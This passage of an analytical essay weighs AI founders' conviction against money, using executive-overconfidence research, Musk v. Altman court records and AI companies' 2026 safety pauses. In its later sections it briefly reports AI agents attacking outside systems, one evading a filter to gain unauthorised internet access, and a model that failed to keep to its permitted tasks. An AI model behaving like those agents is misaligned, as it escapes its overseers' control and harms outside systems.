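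Some evidence supports even the small steps that Thiel distrusts. "Experimentation and Start-up Performance" (2022), by Rembrand Koning, Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji, followed about 35,000 technology startups. Some had adopted A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. Those startups performed 30% to 100% better after a year of use. However, they chose to adopt it, and better-managed startups may have been more likely to do so. The researchers tried to correct for this, but their method was less reliable than a randomised trial.

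### The case for overconfident executives

Confidence can also lead a company to try things a more realistic leader would reject. In "CEO Overconfidence and Innovation", Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) studied large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to valuable stock options for a long time. Companies with overconfident leaders produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. When Galasso and Simcoe compared the same company under different leaders, this measure was still about 25% to 35% higher under overconfident ones. The link was stronger in more competitive industries.

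David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh (2012) reached a similar result in "Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?", which covers 1993 to 2003. They measured executives' confidence using stock options and press descriptions. Companies with overconfident leaders spent more on research and got more patents and citations per research dollar, but only in innovative industries. Their share prices also varied more.

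An executive may keep her stock options because she knows that a promising invention is on the way. She would then look overconfident when she was well informed, and her confidence would not have caused the patents that followed. A board that wants more innovation may also appoint a bold leader and raise the research budget together, so the larger budget could explain the extra patents. Even so, two studies of different periods both found a benefit from overconfidence in innovative, competitive industries, and AI is such an industry.

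These results are more compatible with the trials than they seem. An executive can be too optimistic about a new technology, start work on it for that reason, and still pay close attention to later tests. Overconfidence may help her start projects but hurt her when she should end them. Also, most chief executives of large companies aren't founders, so a company can get this boldness by hiring someone who has it.

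### Why famous founders mislead

People who admire founders usually learn their methods from those who succeeded. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the survivors of a process while overlooking those it removed. An invented example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose 1,000 founders ignore all feedback and another 1,000 adjust to it:

- **Those who ignore it:** ten build companies worth $1 billion each, and the other 990 end up with nothing. The average is $10 million.
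- **Those who adjust:** two build companies worth $1 billion, 300 build companies worth $50 million, and the rest end up with nothing. The average is $17 million.

Founders who ignored feedback did worse on average, and 99% of them failed. But ten of the 12 founders of billion-dollar companies also ignored feedback, so a reader of their biographies would conclude that ignoring it works. To judge a method, we need to know how many people tried it, and failed founders rarely write books about theirs.

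But the result would reverse if each giant company were worth $2 billion. The stubborn founders' companies would average $20 million and the others' $19 million, so an investor who held shares in all of them would slightly prefer the stubborn founders, as Thiel might expect from power-law returns.

The trials can't show which version is closer to the truth. If one startup in 1,000 becomes a giant, roughly the rate the STVP speaker claimed, a study of 759 firms has a 47% chance of including none. It would also have to follow the firms for much longer than a year to see whether any became giants. The trials are therefore good evidence about ordinary startups, but they provide almost no evidence about whether feedback would have stopped someone from building the next Google.

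Survivorship can also distort a founder's view of danger. A company whose conduct carries a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Its founder might take that clean record as proof of good judgement, even though a reckless company would probably have the same record.

### Profit for the firm and harm to other people

Nearly all of these studies measure outcomes for the firm or its owner, such as revenue, survival, patents or money lost. An inventor who ignores good advice mostly wastes his own time and savings. A patent counts the same whether the invention is safe or dangerous. So evidence that boldness produces more innovation doesn't show that boldness would be good for the people outside an AI company who bear part of the risk.

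*Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, comes closer to measuring harm to others. It found that companies with overconfident executives were more likely to be sued by groups of shareholders who said the company had misled them. Unlike the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked, these shareholders had chosen to invest.

A startup can test a web page on thousands of users and correct it the next day, but an AI company can't wait for catastrophes to happen to learn how often they occur. It has to rely on smaller incidents, tests and expert forecasts. Experts on AI catastrophe have no record comparable to the Canadian agency's 411 failing grades, so founders who ignore their forecasts are less clearly making a mistake. A founder's belief that her company can handle the danger also lacks such a record, and the 1985 survey suggests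 that owners are poor judges of their own chances.

Outsiders may be able to improve those judgements. In "Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance" (2015), Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda studied American rules of the early 2000s that made company boards more independent. When companies with overconfident chief executives had to change their boards to comply, they invested less, took fewer risks and performed better. Those that already met the rules didn't change in this way. The result gives some support to embedded evaluators, who would also give an optimistic leader a second opinion, although directors protect shareholders rather than the public. The result also depended on directors' power to overrule the chief executive, which an evaluator who can only report wouldn't have.

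## Court records and insider accounts

OpenAI's directors had the power to overrule their chief executive. They dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later. Much of what outsiders know about that week, and about why OpenAI was founded, comes from a lawsuit Musk brought against the company in 2024. Musk had given OpenAI about $40 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain, and the case made private emails, a diary and sworn testimony public.

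These papers let us compare what founders told the public with what they told each other. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, marks the emails that OpenAI published in its own defence. The rest come from the court file, mostly from exhibits to Musk's complaint. Neither side had reason to publicise emails that hurt its case, and some important conversations left no record. In December 2018, for example, Altman told Musk he would prefer not to discuss fundraising or hardware by email.

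The lawyers also quoted selectively. Musk's side quoted notes from a September 2017 call in which he said he wanted OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of those notes, which show Musk asking how to turn the non-profit into some kind of company with a philanthropic purpose. OpenAI's own extracts have gaps too. Nobody has obtained a comparable set of papers from Google, Meta or Anthropic, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's founders were typical.

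### Why they founded OpenAI

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, now in the court file, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology. Altman had no AI company to protect when he made this argument, which AI founders still make in public. That is good evidence that he believed it, though he was also writing to a rich man who feared AI and whose help he wanted.

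Altman also based the argument on what he expected Google to do. He didn't explain why a second developer would make the first one more careful.

Altman promised in May that the project would "aggressively support" all regulation. But in the June email he suggested holding back a letter on AI regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. The delay shows that Altman planned his public support for regulation around the launch of his own project, but not that he was insincere, since he expected more people to back the letter by then.

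Musk greatly feared DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In an email dated 19 February 2016, which OpenAI later released, he wrote that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to work with great urgency and thought it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. If every laboratory overestimates its competitors, each will believe it is further behind than it is and will hurry.

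Three days later, according to the court file, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people. Altman had already proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year in December 2015, after hearing that DeepMind planned huge counteroffers. So competition with DeepMind shaped OpenAI's decisions from its launch, years before it had a product.

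OpenAI had a private reason for its early openness, recruitment, as well as a public one. In a 2 January 2016 email from the court file, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to share less science as powerful AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment purposes. Musk replied "Yup". In March, Brockman drafted an answer for Wired magazine saying that OpenAI gave away its research because this was best for the world, and that it might later withhold something dangerous. He did not mention recruitment.

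Musk wrote on 8 December 2015 that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent, and his draft warned that the pay was low. The people who accepted such terms, like Anthropic's later recruits, probably already believed in the mission, and investors played no part in selecting them.

### Money and control

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donors were paying for. In an email of 12 July 2017 that OpenAI released, Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. He estimated that developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, with less than $10 billion of hardware. He argued that people call a problem hard when clever people have failed at it, but that the simplest early ideas about AI were right and had only lacked fast computers.

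Sutskever's email shows the founder's trust in a conviction that others reject. He was right about the importance of computing power, but he also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which it was not. A reader who remembers only the correct prediction will overrate his judgement.

The need for money set off a long argument about what kind of organisation OpenAI should be:

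| Date | Writer | Position | Released through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | Musk | An ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would be better | OpenAI |
| 13 July 2017 | Brockman | He, Sutskever and Musk think a non-profit may no longer be right | OpenAI |
| 13 September 2017 | Musk | He would control the new company at first, but not for long | OpenAI |
| 21 September 2017 | Altman | He is still enthusiastic about the non-profit | Court file |
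| 6 November 2017 | Brockman | He and Sutskever want a company with a public mission, but prefer the non-profit to joining Tesla | Both sides |
| 1 February 2018 | Musk | Only Tesla could hope to fund a rival to Google | Court file |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman | OpenAI has created a company that caps investors' returns | Court file |

OpenAI first published some of these emails in March 2024 to show that Musk had backed its plans to become a for-profit business (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). The emails do show this, and his later complaint that a for-profit company betrayed the founding idea is hard to reconcile with his own proposals.

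Brockman's diary complicates OpenAI's account too. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because it would be a lie if they formed a company three months later. He predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that the two men never accepted Musk's terms because they didn't want to deceive him, and that Musk and his staff already knew what they preferred. The diary is compatible with that reply, since Brockman was worrying about a lie, not planning one. Musk knew about the new company by March 2019, when Altman sent him a draft of the announcement. He asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

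OpenAI's founders fought harder over control than over structure. On 20 September 2017, in a letter included in the court file, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. They pointed out that he had worried about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind creating an AI dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. A week earlier, Musk had proposed that his influence would fall to about 25% on a board of 16, but his partners didn't trust him to give up control. He replied to their letter within nine minutes, saying that he'd had enough, and stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this struggle as leading to Altman becoming chief executive.

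Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. They asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was his primary motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions and kept them from pressing the question of control. People rarely admit this to their partners unless it is true, so it is better evidence of financial interest than their opponents' allegations. In another diary entry that Musk's lawyers used, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

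Founders with a financial interest in AI can still sincerely fear catastrophe. In an email of 31 January 2018 that OpenAI released, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also planned to expand OpenAI from 100 people to 900 in two years and build a massive data centre. He could reconcile this growth with his fear because he believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Such optimism may explain much of the founders' haste.

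Brockman reported in the same email that rich people had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a very large appetite for investing in it. Investors could change what OpenAI became without changing anyone's beliefs about AI, just by offering far more money to a company than donors would give to a charity.

In an email on 26 December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and said it needed billions of dollars a year. His forecast was conditional, though OpenAI, which released the email, treats it as a famous misjudgement. OpenAI made a dramatic change within months by creating the for-profit company and seeking billions from investors. Its leaders agreed that it needed far more money but rejected Musk's conclusion that only Tesla could supply it. Their response resembled Altman's advice to listen to criticism before deciding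 whether to act on it.

### What the court decided

The verdict in the case did not settle who was right about OpenAI's promises. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a stated public purpose. She found the early emails highly suggestive but not sufficient on their own, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

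In January 2026 the judge let Musk's main claims go to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). The Republic reported that she cited a 2017 entry from Brockman's diary among her reasons. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no conclusive document had emerged and suggested that the outcome would depend on whether jurors believed Musk or Altman.

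On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide the merits of his claims. The judge adopted their finding. Musk had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two to sue over unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense), according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. For the claims to survive, the harm had to fall after cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said he had understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023.

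Once the jurors found that a claim had been filed too late, they had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form, so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether Microsoft had helped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk called the decision a technicality and attacked the judge as a "terrible activist". OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, an accusation the jurors also didn't rule on.

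Musk promised to appeal, but he had no automatic right to do so yet because other parts of the case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal review of the case up to August 2026, she hadn't granted one and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI appealed that summer in a separate case about trade secrets. In the claims still open against OpenAI and Microsoft, Musk accuses them of restricting competition. The judge doubted those claims because competition in AI is fierce, and she sent both sides to mediation.

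OpenAI attributes Musk's lawsuit to self-interest, since he started xAI in 2023 and sued the next year. His grievance slightly predates xAI. In an October 2022 text to Altman, which OpenAI released, he called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch". But he had wanted to build a rival to Google inside Tesla since at least early 2018, so the text doesn't rule out a competitor's motives.

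### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, including his sister Daniela. Nobody sued over the split, so no large collection of emails about it has become public, and the evidence is mainly what the participants said later.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said he left OpenAI because of disagreements over how to build and sell AI, and over whether the company's leaders could be trusted to do so carefully. He denied that he had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped build GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and bring it to market. He concluded that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

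*Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao, gives a more specific account based on interviews with about 260 people. Hao reports that Amodei and his allies found that Altman had promised Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than he had told them, and that they feared these promises would make it hard to hold back an unsafe model. She also describes Amodei as a driving force behind the rapid scaling-up of GPT-3. OpenAI and Altman declined to cooperate with the book, so it reflects their side less fully.

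Amodei wanted to train bigger models quickly and to have more say over what happened to them afterwards. Both aims fit his belief, which he still holds, that safety research needs powerful models to study. The popular account, in which cautious researchers left reckless colleagues, therefore leaves out a lot.

Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025 about a struggle for power at OpenAI. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of the record. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors, Sutskever had written that Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired, and had criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever thought the conditions unfair but admitted that he didn't know exactly what they were. He had also been on the other side of the dispute, so his account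 is weak evidence of what Amodei asked for.

Even if the memo is right, Amodei may have wanted control because he was ambitious or because he thought it was the only way to make the research safe. Musk's demand for control in 2017 could also have had either motive.

Conviction explains this departure better than money does. In 2020 the founders gave up senior jobs at a leading laboratory for a company with no product. They had built GPT-3, though, and could expect investors' interest, and Anthropic raised $124 million within months. Their conviction was at least as much about whom to trust as about how fast to develop AI. They chose one another because they agreed, which helps to explain why Anthropic's leaders hold such similar views today. These accounts come from people who went on to compete with OpenAI, and they have good reason to remember the quarrel as a matter of principle.

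### The dismissal of Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Within days, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not about safety practices, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, wrote that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Both accounts contradicted the many outsiders who had assumed that the directors were trying to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast. A review by the law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion in March 2024 and blamed a loss of trust, but OpenAI published only a summary of it.

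Sutskever's testimony supports the complaint about candour. At the request of the independent directors, he had prepared a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He had considered this for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear.

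His evidence was weaker than his conclusion. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he testified that it didn't occur to him to check her accounts with the other people involved. He now says secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. When he testified, he still had a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These facts could have made him gentler towards the company, but he didn't take back the accusation.

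One item in Sutskever's memo concerns both Altman's candour and OpenAI's safety checks. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department didn't think GPT-4 Turbo needed this review, and that the company's top lawyer didn't know where Altman had got that idea. If the story is true, Altman misled a colleague about a safety check. But Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

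Helen Toner, one of the directors, made a broader complaint on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's startup fund. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. All three complaints concern whether the board could supervise Altman when he controlled the information it received.

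The testimony therefore only partly supports the story of safety against speed. Nothing in it suggests that the directors would have dismissed a chief executive who released models just as fast and kept them fully informed. The directors also weren't a united safety faction. Weeks earlier, Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic at OpenAI's expense. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her. But the directors' job was to make sure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, and they couldn't judge whether it was safe to move fast if they couldn't believe what Altman told them.

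Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley owned no shares in OpenAI and most plausibly acted out of conviction. Adam D'Angelo, who probably asked for the memo, had more mixed interests because he also ran a company with its own chatbot business.

Self-interest and circumstances do more to explain why Altman came back. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. They may also have believed in Altman, and the letter doesn't show how many signed for which reason. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

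Microsoft's offer also meant that the directors couldn't slow AI development by refusing to reinstate Altman, since the same people would have continued the work elsewhere. Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the company's mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that this wasn't such a case.

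That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had proposed it. He recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea, that Toner was the most supportive director, and that he was very unhappy about it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's 2018 charter had promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI first. Anthropic wasn't that close in 2023, so the promise didn't apply, but Sutskever explained his opposition to the merger by saying, "I just didn't want to."

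Sutskever now expects that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at using power, and that a saint would find it very hard to reach that position. On this view, contests inside companies decide who leads more than investors' tastes do. Altman's return is consistent with this, since he got his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. But his employees may have wanted him back because he ran the company well, and a single contest can't show whether he won through skill at gaining power or skill at the job.

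## What the companies did when speed and safety conflicted

The Musk case made public what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other when their models were still weak. By 2026 AI companies had models that could break into other companies' systems, and they had begun to lose sales and part of their lead by being cautious. Some companies changed earlier safety promises, paused training or held back a model, while others kept up a fast release schedule.

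### Promises to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

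Kaplan's reason is somewhat persuasive. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be no safer. But a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead will rarely apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The old promise mattered most in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

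In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that matches safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

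The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, refusing them the same help protects fewer people. But if a rival's agents might escape their developer's control, releasing more agents that might escape adds to the danger.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they favoured an option to slow down, on condition that companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Within months, in the autumn, both companies slowed some of their own work without any such agreement, although their formal commitments did not require them to.

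### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic began holding back Mythos, its most capable model, in the same month it gave up its promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write programs to exploit them without human guidance. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article very critical of Anthropic, reports that the company withheld the model until June. Amodei later wrote that the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

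Outsiders can't check that estimate, but a company that keeps its best model from the public is giving up revenue. The restraint was also imperfect, since an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The government was more cautious in that case than Anthropic, which had already waited four months.

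Anthropic was ahead again when it announced its next delay, on 30 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores from the research firm Artificial Analysis, whose index combines several tests of AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's newest model 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for a new model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay equals almost half of it. A company that cared only about money should want limits that apply to every company and preserve its lead, but this delay applies only to Anthropic.

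Other steps back up the announcement. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. The company now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But small-scale research continues, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin.

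The delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the work start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

The best evidence that something changed is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before its listing, so the delay wasn't a later gesture to impress regulators.

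Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic repeatedly issues warnings close to a product launch or a sale of shares. This proves little, because the company releases models so often. It released new models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. More than half of the days from September to November fell within ten days of one of those dates, so a warning issued on a random day would probably have seemed timed to a launch too.

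A better criticism is that the delay didn't affect current products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the listing, and the lost weeks will mostly affect sales in 2027. The share price doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

Anthropic also adopted a much shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable, though researchers can use it for safety and security work. The wait delays the next model by seven days if the new one doubles the speed of research, and by almost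 13 days if it makes research ten times faster.

Even two weeks could help researchers find a serious fault before a new model starts shaping the next one. But Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that the company hasn't said anyone will check compliance or publish a record of how employees use the model. The evaluators inside Anthropic could do this if the company gave them the records.

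### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI could lose control of its agents before selling them. It also contributed to Altman's shift towards pacing AI development.

On 18 August OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its own framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

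On 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter and reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model gained unauthorised internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

The September escape came 23 days after the August restart, so whatever OpenAI had fixed in August wasn't enough. It might have found the remaining weakness earlier if it had waited longer. But its second response was broader, stopping testing and some internal use as well as training. A leader determined to dismiss small early signals would be unlikely to have stopped that much work because an agent had asked a chatbot a question.

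In September OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was permitted to do. This is one of the clearest cases of a company choosing safety over a launch, because OpenAI had a model and a planned release date. In July the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index, had said companies planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", but OpenAI's decision on Astra did not fit that description.

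Besides conviction, there may have been commercial and political reasons for the decision. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the decision fits Zuckerberg's argument that unsafe models are bad business. After July, another attack by OpenAI's agents would also have made strict regulation much more likely.

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". By mid-November, Mynavi News reported, Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's index. These rivals might have gained on OpenAI even without the pause, but losing weeks matters when companies release new models this often.

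OpenAI introduced a new flagship on 17 November, seven weeks after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents one model for the hardest projects and a cheaper one for everyday work. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for self-improvement, meaning it could speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

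Less than two weeks later, Altman called for limits on superintelligence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked him for worrying about progress as though someone else were in charge of it. The release is consistent with the warning if GPT-6.2 is well below the point where Altman thinks limits should begin. But without a stated threshold, nobody can tell which model the company would refuse to build.

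The Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model internally before employees used it widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on internal deployment, but it came out on the day of the release, so its date doesn't show whether OpenAI assessed those risks before or after its staff started using the models. That order matters more than what customers can do with the finished product, because two escapes had happened inside the company.

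### Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg offered Meta's delay of its Muse models as evidence that companies can set their own pace. Outsiders can't tell how much Meta gave up without knowing how long the delay was and what test results prompted it. Meta also had less to lose than the leaders because its models trailed theirs. In late October its Muse Wonder Full scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 57 to 59 for the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

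A company may also delay a model because it performs poorly. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed a large model called Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. There is no evidence that this happened with Muse, but a company has an incentive to describe such a delay as caution. Meta could clarify the reason for the Muse delay by publishing what it found and what it changed.

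Musk's warnings about AI are older and stronger than Zuckerberg's, but his company has been less careful. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. A day later xAI launched a more powerful model, Grok 4, but didn't publish a safety report on it until August. The following winter, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, after regulators opened investigations and two countries blocked Grok.

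The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found no procedure linking the results of dangerous-capability tests to release decisions. Without such a procedure, a launch could go ahead even if a test revealed a serious danger.

Musk might answer that xAI has to catch up before it can influence anyone. Grok 4.7 scored only 34 on the index in October, far behind the leaders. That could explain why xAI hurries to release models, but it is a poor excuse for having no safety team, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford. Musk's record is good evidence that even sincere, long-standing fear of AI doesn't by itself make a company careful.

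### Google and Microsoft

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder, but founders still hold important positions in the company's AI work. Google released models quickly in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI was recovering from its pause. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October, Carbon on 28 October and Neon on 18 November. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks.

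Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, told reporters that Carbon "illustrates the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward". He added that Google's researchers and models were working together to advance capabilities faster while strengthening safeguards. Amodei wants a waiting period that would slow this use of models to speed up AI research.

Google took some safety precautions with Gemini 4 Carbon. Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Google first released the model to a limited group of people who defend computer systems, while it continued to test its safeguards. Google made Carbon generally available 13 days later, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The number of releases exaggerates the rate of progress, because Neon is a cheaper model that improved only slightly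 on Carbon.

Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, but Google weakened its own promise to pause and kept releasing models. He may support only a pause that everyone joins. That position would be coherent, and the prisoner's dilemma predicts it for a leader who fears both the technology and losing the race.

Microsoft made its clearest choice between speed and safety in February 2023, when it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine using OpenAI's GPT-4. Satya Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited their length. Nadella, a hired executive rather than a founder, had hurried to beat a rival and then corrected the product in response to feedback. His support for pacing in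 2026 may be just as sincere as Altman's, but he has less to lose from it because Microsoft also sells other companies' models.

### How an outside panel rated the companies

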